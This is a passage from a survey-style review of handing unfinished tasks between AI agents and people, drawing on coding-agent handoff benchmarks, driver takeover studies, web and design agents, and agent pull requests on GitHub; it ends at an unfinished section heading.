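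In one of their examples, a single step mattered to one finisher but not the other. The task was to fit peaks in a spectrum whose horizontal scale first had to be converted. Qwen took over before Sol had worked out the conversion, fitted peaks on the wrong scale and failed. When Qwen took over at the next checkpoint, after Sol had checked the conversion against the data, it succeeded. Sol solved the whole task when it worked alone, so it didn't need to be given the conversion.

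### Saving effort and raising success

KC and Budathoki found that passing on the record helped in all of their main comparisons. They interrupted Qwen at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They stopped it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result following an edit and, in the 31 tasks that got that far, after its first edit following a failed test. They tested the three finishers with the files alone, the full record, a prose summary and a structured note. The structured note has fixed fields for details such as the changed files, the last test and its result, remaining doubts, edits that may need undoing, and a recommended next action.

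The table shows changes from receiving the files alone. Effort is the median number of logged actions and observations.

| Finisher | Effort with full record | Effort with either note | Success with full record | Success with either note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −59% | −44 to −46% | +6.1 points | +4.4 to +5.0 |
| Gemma | −57% | −20 to −33% | +6.6 | +1.1 to +1.7 |
| Devstral | −58% | −29 to −30% | +14.9 | +9.4 to +10.5 |

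The savings in effort are large and consistent, but the gains in success from notes could be due to chance for Qwen and Gemma. With the full record, the opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with a note. The full record still cut the total text the finishers read by 50 to 59%, because they spent less time rediscovering what Qwen had done. The savings from notes do not account for the effort of writing them.

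Part of the gain in success came from leaving working repairs alone. With the full record, Devstral ended with a working repair in 27 more cases than with the files alone. In 12 of these it completed an unfinished repair, and in 11 it preserved one that already worked. In the other four, Qwen's edits had broken something else, and Devstral fixed it.

The record helped most after a failed test, where it raised Devstral's success rate from 19.4% to 38.7%. The files show what Qwen changed, but not which test had failed or what Qwen was trying to fix. Notes can lose these details too. In one case, the finisher produced a working repair with either the full record or the prose summary, but failed with the structured note, which left the test results unclear. In another, the finisher succeeded only with the structured note.

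These results are mostly compatible with the finding that a stronger model does better without the record, because the finishers in KC and Budathoki's main experiment were no stronger than the sender. The experiment used three open-weight models of 24 to 31 billion parameters, and Qwen, the sender, was also the most successful finisher when given only the files. Devstral, the weakest of the three, gained the most from the record, which fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that the record helps when the finisher is weaker.

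KC and Budathoki repeated the experiment with Gemma and Devstral as senders, so some handoffs went to a finisher stronger than the sender. The full record reduced effort in all nine pairings, but they do not report success rates for these handoffs, so it is unclear whether the record misled the stronger models.

They also use a different baseline, comparing ways of passing on the same files and never letting a finisher start again from the original program. A record can make inherited files easier to use even if the finisher would have done better without the files or the record. Ganz and colleagues' restart row reveals this possibility.

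The outcome measures also differ, and less effort is not always a good sign. For the GPT pair, the full record reduced the stronger model's effort and cost but also lowered its success rate. This handoff would look like a success if judged by effort alone. The instructions may also have helped in KC and Budathoki's experiment, where every finisher was told to treat the record as historical notes and check it against the files. Ganz and colleagues' message about the change of model had a small effect, but it gave no such warning, so it does not rule out a benefit from KC and Budathoki's instructions. A direct test would use those instructions with a much stronger finisher and include a restart.

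### Notes and the models that read them

A full record may be too long to pass on, so Li, Maeda and colleagues also compared ways of choosing what to keep. Their benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 300 tasks on finding code and 739 on continuing a conversation, a customer-service job or a report on unfinished programming work. The six finishers received either the last part of the original record or structured notes of the same length. The notes, written by GPT-4.1, listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

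All six models found relevant code more accurately with the notes. The gains were largest where the relevant files had appeared only early in the record. The notes contained 93.0% of the relevant file locations that had appeared before the handoff, compared with 12.6% for the last part of the record.

Results on the continuation tasks depended more on which model finished the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained most from the notes, meeting 85.8% of the requirements on average with them and 78.0% without them. Kimi K2's average fell from 82.8% to 79.5% with the notes. It did 6.1 points better on conversations but 9.4 points worse on customer-service jobs, where it had to use tools. The notes improved the result for at least one model on 536 of the 739 tasks, but for all six models on only 48.

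The form of the notes also mattered. GPT-5.4 met 92.8% of the requirements with structured notes, 89.7% with the last part of the record, and 87.3% with a prose summary. Some summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, but structured notes still led summaries by 3.0 points on tasks without length problems or unequal information. All six models did better still with the complete record, though it required a longer prompt.

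How much the notes help also depends on the scoring. They raised the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement by 7 to 12 points, even for Kimi. When Li, Maeda and colleagues added a requirement about reporting an order's status in a particular field, the notes lowered this share for five of the six models, though most of these decreases could be due to chance. The programming tasks also provide limited evidence about repairs, because the finisher only reports on the work without editing any files.

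A finisher may repeat an action after reading that it is complete. In 19 customer-service tasks, both the notes and the last part of the record showed that a customer's address had already been updated. Six models attempted each task once with the notes and once with the record. They repeated the update in two of the 114 attempts with the notes and in none of the 114 with the record. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each repeated it once, on the same task, and Qwen then ended without submitting the report, which was the only work left. Across all the customer-service tasks, such errors occurred in less than 1% of attempts with either form of handoff.

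### When starting again is impossible

An agent that takes over an unfinished task can repeat an address update with little harm, but not a payment. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user has confirmed which invoice to pay, and the first model has paid it, but another model takes over before the receipt is sent. Restarting would pay the invoice twice, choosing a different invoice would ignore the user's decision, and declaring the task finished would leave the receipt unsent. In a software repair, the model that takes over can usually restore the original files, so it can still restart.

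Their method gives the finisher a specification of what remains. Before the finisher proposes anything, the system uses the request, the record and confirmed receipts to make a fixed list of what is settled and what is still owed. The finisher then submits its whole plan. The system checks that the plan covers every open item and repeats nothing, and only then allows actions that change anything. It counts an item as done only with evidence from the live system, such as confirmation that the receipt arrived.

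The order of these steps matters because a check on individual actions can block a second payment but cannot detect that the plan omits sending the receipt. To find an omission, the system must compare the whole plan with a list it has already made itself, and it will miss any omitted item that the list also lacks. In an audit, the lists included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the remaining work required.

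Deng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 together succeeded on 70.8% of tasks at 34.6% of the cost of GPT-5.5 alone, which succeeded on 69.6%. Luna and Sol together also succeeded on 70.8%, at 22.0% of the cost of Sol alone, which succeeded on 70.0%. These handoffs kept the stronger model's success rate, unlike those in which Sol continued from Luna's coding record. The two sets of tasks differ too much to show that the specification was the reason, but it gives the finisher the settled facts without requiring it to follow the earlier model's reasoning.

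### Who reaches a good position and who finishes from it

A comparison of two agents' overall success rates cannot show whether the better one is a better finisher or just gets itself into better positions. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, separate the two by letting one version of a model begin a task and another finish it. One version had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other had gone through reinforcement learning. If sender W acts until the handoff and finisher R acts afterwards, the success rate is

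J(W, R) = E[V^R(s)], averaged over the states s that W produces.

The sender determines which states occur, and the finisher determines the value of each state. With two versions of a model there are four combinations:

| Test | Imitation throughout | Imitation starts, RL finishes | RL starts, imitation finishes | RL throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% |
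| Travel planning, 3 billion | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| Travel planning, 7 billion | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| Household tasks, familiar rooms | 5.0% | 9.2% | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Household tasks, new rooms | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% |

Switching to the finisher trained by reinforcement learning always helped, but it helped two to five times as much when the same version had also started the task. In the new rooms, the better finisher added 7 points after the weaker start and 31 after the better one. How much of the total improvement of 73 points came from better finishing therefore depends on which agent we change first. If we change the finisher first, finishing accounts for 7 points and starting for 67. If we change the starter first, finishing accounts for 31 and starting for about 42. Both calculations add up to the total because the middle terms cancel, as they do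 in the performance difference lemma.

Household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld show why the two abilities reinforce each other. Liu and Qian handed off each task at the first state exactly two actions from success, and verified that distance by trying every possible pair of actions. In the new rooms, the imitation version reached such a state in 13.3% of runs and the reinforcement-learning version in 82.5%. They then had both versions try to finish from identical copies of the 115 states that either version had reached. The imitation version finished 56.5% of them, and the reinforcement-learning version finished 95.7%.

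The better finisher led by 50 points on states that the weaker sender had produced and by 37 points on the other states. Its overall benefit was still smaller after the weaker start, because that start seldom led to a position from which anyone could finish in two actions. Improving the finisher therefore helps little when the sender rarely reaches such a position.

Comparing each version only on the states it reached would be misleading. The imitation version reached one in only 16 runs, covering six of the 30 tasks, while the other version reached one in 99 runs, covering 28 tasks. Those six tasks may be unusually easy. Liu and Qian therefore count runs that never reach such a state as failures in the overall comparison, and they compare the finishers on identical copies of the states.

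The finishers in ALFWorld had only two actions, which makes the test strict. In one task, the model had picked up a pencil and needed to put it on a shelf. The imitation version planned to go straight to the nearest shelf but used its first action to look around the room, and failed. With a third action it might well have succeeded. In the travel-planning test, the finisher could make up to four further decisions, but the handover came just before the sender's last one, so the test mostly measures how well the finisher turns collected information into a plan. All the models belong to the Qwen family.

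### Partial credit that names no finisher

Researchers can also score an unfinished or failed task by how much of it is done. AgentBoard, an earlier benchmark, used subgoals that people had specified by hand. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, have a language model write a checklist for each task from its instructions and official tests. Another model then reads the record of a run and marks each item as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to tell. The score is

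number of satisfied items / number of items that the record makes it possible to judge.

This score is 1 for a failed run that satisfied all nine items. A second version counts the failure on the official tests as a tenth, unsatisfied item, which lowers the score to 0.9. The run's log supported the first nine items, but the saved file did not pass the tests.

Scores like this show differences that a pass-or-fail grade doesn't. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without access to written instructions for a procedure. In the 879 pairs where both runs failed, the instructions raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. In another test, an agent that had to publish a software package completed four of six items but never started the server. That detail is more useful for improving the agent than a failing grade.

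The checklist scores are a modest guide to success. They ranked a successful run above a failed one 68.9% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 61.9% for a model that gave each run a single overall grade. On SWE-bench Verified, 58 of 74 such pairs received the same checklist score, because the logs often lacked the evidence needed to tell the runs apart.

A checklist score, unlike a continuation value, is the same whoever finishes the task. At the 110 points where KC and Budathoki's interrupted repairs were still unfinished, Qwen completed 23.6% from the files alone and Devstral 13.6%, but any checklist would give both models the same starting score for those files. A checklist would also not show that Opus was better off without Haiku's edits, because a partial repair can satisfy several items and still be harder to finish than an untouched program.

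A checklist is useful for finding which requirements an agent keeps missing, and it only requires reading each old log once. To decide whether to continue, restart or change models, we need the success rate of each agent that might take over, so we have to save the environment and run each agent from that point. With either measure, we still need the official tests to decide whether the task is done.

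Scores for separate stages of a task are measured for a particular agent, but they usually assume that the agent starts each stage from correct earlier work. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose multiplying these scores and comparing the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time from a clean start should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, ordinary accumulation of errors does not fully explain the result, and its earlier work may be making the later repairs harder.

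Flawed earlier work also seems to hinder the agent that produced it. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents repair a series of faults in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when each repair started from correct earlier work, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier edits. Of 663 failures on later faults in one setting, 318 were on faults that the same systems could repair when starting from the correct version. Some of the loss from handing flawed work to a new agent would therefore have occurred even if the original agent had continued.

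## Studies of people who take over from machines

A researcher can restart a language model from the same saved point hundreds of times, but a person remembers earlier attempts and has often been doing something else while the machine worked. Both differences affect how well people finish a machine's task and how precisely an experiment can measure this. Most of the measurements come from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars.

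### Takeover times in automated driving

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film but must take control when the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings. The time budget is how long the car has before it reaches the problem at its current speed. The takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

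Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Individual averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79, the longest coming from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

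| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

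The rows on devices and closed eyes compare finishers, because the road situation stays the same and only the driver's condition changes. The row on time budgets compares inherited situations. Drivers with more time probably take longer because they don't need to hurry, so a long takeover time does not always mean the driver could not have acted sooner.

It is hard to hold the person fixed across two takeovers because a driver who has already taken over once is about a second faster, a difference almost as large as the effect of putting down a phone. Researchers can vary the order of conditions or use a different group of drivers for each one. The collection includes both kinds of experiment, but neither design gives two takeovers by the same person with the same experience.

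### Why the same road position is worth less to a distracted driver

Suppose a car alerts its driver to take over 7 seconds before it reaches a blocked lane, a common warning time in experiments. A driver who responds after 2.5 seconds has 4.5 seconds left to brake or change lanes. If holding a phone delays the response by another 1.3 seconds, 3.2 seconds remain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews an experiment in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen limit. By that standard, only the driver without the phone has enough time, even though the car was in the same position and moving at the same speed when it alerted each driver.

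The driver's first action also does not show that they understand what is happening on the road. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats a driver's gaze, grasp of the traffic, intention to take over and ability to drive as separate parts of readiness, which develop at different speeds. A driver who has been watching the road may already know that a lorry is coming up on the left, while one who has been reading a message has to find that out after the takeover request, as the car keeps moving. In the terms used for handoffs between models, the request is a very short message that tells the driver to act but leaves out most of what the car has observed.

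Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on these transitions. Experimenters recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation and on what they counted as a good result. In the cases where the review could compare the two, the recommended budget left an average of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this particular driver will need and add a buffer:

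time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

A time budget based on the average driver would be too short for many people, because a minority take much longer than average. Conditions that slow the average driver also make drivers differ more from one another, and the mean takeover time and its standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 in the experiments collected by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. The buffer has to cover errors in the prediction as well as the time needed to steer.

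A takeover request can also come too early. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the driver's takeover time and then get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. In one experiment, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

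Two meta-analyses of takeover time reached opposite results on urgency and traffic. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found shorter times in urgent situations. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer times. Traffic added about half a second in the first analysis but was associated with shorter times in the second.

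Researchers may disagree about urgency partly because they stop timing the takeover at different points. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* reports an experiment in which drivers in more urgent situations reacted sooner but took longer to complete the whole takeover, especially the phase in which they regained stable control. They also steered and braked more violently.

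In the analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times also went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Takeover time is therefore a poor substitute for the continuation value. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second has a better takeover time than one who looks first and changes lanes smoothly after three. The correlation does not show that reacting quickly causes crashes, since a dangerous situation can produce both.

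Other measures have similar defects. Some researchers score a takeover by how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can improve this score by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant and may make people less willing to use the system again.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, with only five of the 129 experiments using a real car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found no significant effect of how realistic the simulator was, but Liang and colleagues cite comparisons in which times in real cars differed substantially from those in simulators. The direction of the effect of holding a phone probably carries over to real roads, but the exact number of seconds is less likely to.

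### Losing track of an automated task

Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor it throughout. In a meta-analysis, *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and do other things when such a system was on.

Psychologists call the general difficulty the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave participants different amounts of help. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide what to do and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working on the problem to watching the system work on it.

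A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance while the system worked but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm seemed most likely once the system began choosing actions as well as analysing information. A person who still has to make the choice presumably has a reason to keep the situation in mind.

Where drivers were looking is only one of many influences on how well they understand the situation when they take over. *Driver situation awareness for regaining control*, a review of 34 studies, identifies 23 influences and groups them under the driver, the driving task and system, the traffic situation, and whatever else the driver was doing.

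Most formal deferral rules, which determine when to hand a task over, treat the person's skill in a given state as fixed. But if a person loses track while the machine works, each further step by the machine can lower the value of a later handover, even when the step is good. Suppose a driver who takes over now would avoid an accident 98% of the time. The car could continue for another ten minutes and reach an equally easy stretch of road, but by then the driver would be absorbed in a film and would avoid an accident only 95% of the time. An analysis that recorded only the road would rate the two handovers as equal.

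A car could try to keep the driver informed by talking to them. Feng considers a car that approaches roadworks and asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may just be complying, and the request has also changed what they were doing. Asking which lane is open would give better evidence of understanding, but answering takes attention and time that the driver may need for the manoeuvre. Feng recommends testing whether drivers can do what is required in time after such conversations, and including silence among the options compared.

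### When web users step in

A person supervising an AI agent on the web usually has time to think, and can also give control back. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how 20 people supervised such an agent. Each person completed 10 standard tasks, such as finding a used car on a particular site, and 10 of their own choice. The agent, based on GPT-4o, highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

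On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps over the 400 tasks, but these averages imply only about 500.) Users stepped in to correct errors, to get past menus and captchas that the agent could not handle, and sometimes to prevent an irreversible mistake. They also stepped in when they discovered what they wanted during the task. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might not think to name a brand until it chose the wrong one.

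Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did, and how often the agent acted again afterwards:

- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often, also rather late, and returned control some of the time.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier, for short periods, and consistently returned control.
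- "Hands-off" users let the agent finish.

An agent working with a takeover user needs to choose steps that leave a page the person can finish from. With a collaborative user, it has to continue from whatever the person does next. But the groups are tentative, since the researchers chose to look for four groups among only 20 people, all aged between 20 and 30.

The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The better model rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, the same score as a rule that always predicts "no intervention". On the 251 test steps, the model's published rates correspond to 16 predicted interventions, of which eight were right, and 29 missed ones. It was therefore more useful than the rule, but it still missed most interventions.

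An agent that used these predictions to decide when to ask got average ratings 36.8% higher than the original's. Four of its 16 raters had taken part in the first study, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions. The ratings also don't show whether more tasks succeeded. Predicting when users intervene doesn't establish when they should, because users sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss mistakes.

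Users in the study had the same standard tasks, but the unfinished work differed from user to user. Each user chose when to intervene, and the page they saw then came from a mixture of their own clicks and the agent's. To measure what a page was worth to takeover and collaborative users, researchers would have to give both groups the same saved page.

### Designers who work while the agent works

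Sometimes there is no single moment of handoff. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages. The designers could watch the agent add elements step by step.

In the first study, 10 designers used the visible progress to judge where the agent was heading and to prepare the next part. Many also wanted to correct the work directly. But the agent recorded changes to the canvas without noting who had made them, so it sometimes misread or reversed a designer's edit. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening. Coding agents have a similar problem with inherited files, but this agent failed to recognise the person's contribution while it was still working.

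The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which separates the user's changes from its own and revises its plan when the two conflict. Twelve other designers used it for a set task and an open one. The next stage was an interview in which they watched recordings and explained what they had done. The study divides their work into 255 turns, each covering the agent's response to one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour:

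| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the agent's task or its unfinished output | 33.7% |
| Gave new spoken instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

Some designers completed a part the agent had not yet reached. Others copied an unfinished element and developed the copy while the agent continued with the original, so the same partial work had two finishers. Designers also edited one element to show the agent what to do with the rest, which they found easier than describing small differences in spacing.

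Designers intervened in 15.3% of turns because the agent's work was poor, in 14.5% because they wanted a usable result sooner, and in 10.6% because of a misunderstanding of the task. Designers who did not yet know what the agent could do tended to watch even when they saw a reason to act. Their contribution therefore depended on what they expected of the agent as well as on the state of the canvas.

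Son, Kim and colleagues did not score the finished designs against those of designers who waited for the agent to finish, so the study explains when people want to join in, but not whether joining in produces better pages. Separating the user's edits may have made intervention easier, which would fit the change between the two studies, but the designers and tasks also differed.

### Takeovers in professional software

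*ProSoftArena* (2026) measures success with and without a human takeover. The benchmark tests AI agents on programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and it makes this comparison in VSCode, a code editor. In one condition, an expert watched the agent, took control after a serious error or before an irreversible one, made a correction and handed control back. In another, the agent could ask for help.

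| Agent and type of task | Agent alone | Expert takes over when needed | Agent asks for help | Expert's time in control, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operation | 55.6% | 100.0% | 55.6% | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, task with many steps | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operation | 38.9% | 100.0% | 38.9% | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, task with many steps | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62.4 s |

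The times are from the condition in which the expert took over. The percentages are consistent with 18 basic and 15 longer tasks. If those were the numbers, asking for help let each agent complete one additional longer task and no additional basic ones. The agents hardly ever asked. On longer tasks, GPT-5 asked for help 0.3 times per task, while the expert watching it found 2.9 occasions to step in.

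The gains from takeovers are large, but they are weak evidence of saved labour. Across all the programs in the benchmark, people needed an average of 14.8 seconds for a basic operation and 83.1 seconds for a longer task. On basic operations, the experts spent about as long correcting the agents as a person would normally take to do the whole job. On the longer tasks they spent less time in control, but they also had to watch the agent throughout, and a quarter to a third of the tasks still failed. The comparison is rough because the VSCode tasks may be easier or harder than the average.

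*ProSoftArena* compares an agent working alone with a team of agent and expert on the same tasks. The weaker agent gained more from the expert, but it also received more help, so its larger gain could come from more recoverable mistakes, more work by the expert, or both. To test the effect of the state the expert inherits, an experiment could stop both agents at a fixed point and have experts finish the tasks from the saved screens without knowing which agent produced them.

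### Reviewing a finished attempt and redoing it

The expert in OpenAI's GDPval accounting comes in only after the model has finished. If M is the time the model takes, R the time an expert takes to review the result, H the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's attempt is good enough, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

An average task took an expert 404 minutes, and an average review took 109. The model took only a few minutes. GPT-5's speed-up of 1.12 corresponds to an expected time of about 361 minutes, which implies a w of about 39%. The higher figure of 1.39 assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, which takes (M + R)/w on average.

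If review time stayed the same, raising w to 80% would give a speed-up of about 2.1, still well below Lijo's upper limit of 3.6.

The formula also assumes that when an attempt fails, the expert starts again and takes the full H minutes, so the rejected draft neither helps nor harms. If experts could repair a rejected draft in half the time a fresh start takes, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.7 instead of 1.12. A draft with a hidden mistake could have the opposite effect, as Haiku's edits did for Opus. OpenAI did not measure repairs, so its calculation compares two ways of getting a task done but does not show how much an unfinished or faulty attempt is worth to the person who takes over.

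### Advice on a single decision

Much research on people and AI concerns a narrower situation, in which a system recommends an answer and a person accepts it or works out their own. Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate, and argued that it need not be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case oneself costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a and the AI with probability p on a given case, accepting the advice is better when

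p > a − λ/(1 + β).

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time on the half of cases where it is confident, and 70% of the time on the rest. A second system is right 95% and 55% of the time. The first is more accurate overall, at 80% versus 75%. But a person who understands both systems will solve the harder half themselves either way, so the first system's higher accuracy there doesn't help them. The team's score, which counts errors and effort, is 0.65 per case with the first system and 0.70 with the second.

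This is related to training a classifier to specialise where the expert is weak, but here the person decides which cases to keep, so the advantage depends on the person knowing when the system is reliable. Bansal and colleagues tested their training method on real datasets but used a mathematical model of the human decision, so their results support the argument about incentives more than any prediction about how people would behave.

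In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%.

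The results for the birds and the hotel reviews fit the general pattern. Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong.

These results bear only indirectly on unfinished work. Wrongly accepting advice about one bird doesn't make the next photograph harder to identify, whereas a bad step in a takeover changes the situation the person has to deal with next. Only about a tenth of the results in the meta-analysis came from creating something, such as a text or an image, where people may build on what the AI produced. Human-AI teams did better on these tasks than on decisions. But all the experiments compared the team's performance with that of its members, and that comparison alone doesn't show whether a team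 did badly because the AI left poor material or because the person used good material poorly.

### Cooperative games with human partners

In a cooperative game, each player's move becomes the other's starting point. Researchers often use the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver dishes. If an agent fetches onions while its partner is waiting for a plate, it leaves the team in a worse position, but the same move might be ideal if the partner was about to fetch the plate.

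Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an agent to play with partners it had not trained with. It practised with many simulated partners of different ability and style, and learned to maximise its average result over all of them. Because the agent cannot observe a partner's policy directly, one part of it tracks the game and chooses a "skill", a way of playing that lasts for several moves, and another part chooses the moves.

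Agents of this kind often end up with several skills that all do the same thing, which leaves them nothing to adapt with. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a reward for making the skills distinct:

r = KL(π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s)).

The first policy gives the probability of each move in state s under skill z, and the second averages those probabilities over all the skills the agent might choose. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If two skills lead to the same moves, the reward is zero. If the agent chooses each skill half the time, and one always fetches an onion while the other always fetches a plate, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The agent is also still rewarded for finishing dishes, so it should not benefit from skills that are merely different.

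According to Ahmad and colleagues, the agent did better than the alternatives when paired with new simulated partners, a program that imitated human players, and real people. This is useful evidence that training for varied partners can help an agent work with people. But the scores are for whole teams, so a higher score could mean that the agent left its partner in better positions, coped better with the positions its partner left, or did more of the cooking.

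Swapping the agents mid-game would help separate these causes. Researchers could save the kitchens two agents left behind, give them to people in random order, and have the same third agent play alongside each person for the rest of the game. Any difference in the final score would then come from the inherited kitchen. The chess experiment by Narayanan and colleagues came close to this design, but a chess position is far easier to reproduce than a driver's state of mind or a half-finished web page.

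## What code repositories show about who finishes agents' work

Public code repositories record many thousands of tasks that agents began in real projects. On the hosting site GitHub, a contributor usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description. Other people or programs can comment on it, ask for revisions or add their own commits, which are saved sets of changes. Somebody usually merges the pull request into the project's main code or closes it unmerged, but some stay open indefinitely.

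Most studies of agents' pull requests use the same collection, AIDev, so they don't independently confirm one another. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code made to popular projects. The collection ends in July 2025, so the agents in it were much weaker than today's.

Researchers recognise an agent's work by the account that submitted it, the name of the branch, or a line in a commit that names the agent as co-author. Code that developers copy from an agent and submit themselves leaves no such trace. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes its "human" group as primarily rather than exclusively human. Codex's commits are particularly hard to identify because, unlike its pull requests, they appear under the developer's own login and are rarely marked. *Who Finishes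 the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found a marker on fewer than 2% of these commits.

### What a merge shows

A merge shows that somebody with permission accepted the changes, but not that the agent finished them alone or that they work. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests by agents. In 28 of them the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits. They found neither in 288 and could not tell in 20. The reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, test settings and the project's conventions, which suggests that the agents often lacked information about the project rather than programming skill.

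A rejection is just as hard to interpret. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 126 had a visible technical failure, 110 were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no clear reason for rejection.

Estimates of how often people add to an agent's work before the decision vary widely. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) gives the highest.

| Study | What it counts | Share |
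|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | Merged pull requests to which a reviewer added commits | 7.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests, excluding Codex, with at least one commit not attributed to an agent | 45.9% |
| Raida | Merged or closed pull requests that one person both reviewed and added commits to | 78.9% |

We can't tell from these records how often people finish agents' work. Raida treats unmarked commits as human, so many of the commits behind the 78.9% may be Codex's own. Peralta and colleagues report the lowest figure, with a reviewer's commits in only one of 167 merged Codex pull requests, but they may have missed human work because a developer's edits there can look exactly like Codex's. The middle figure excludes Codex but still counts other agents' unmarked commits as somebody else's.

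Reviewers also hand work back to the agent. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 25.9% of the review comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

### Work that nobody merged

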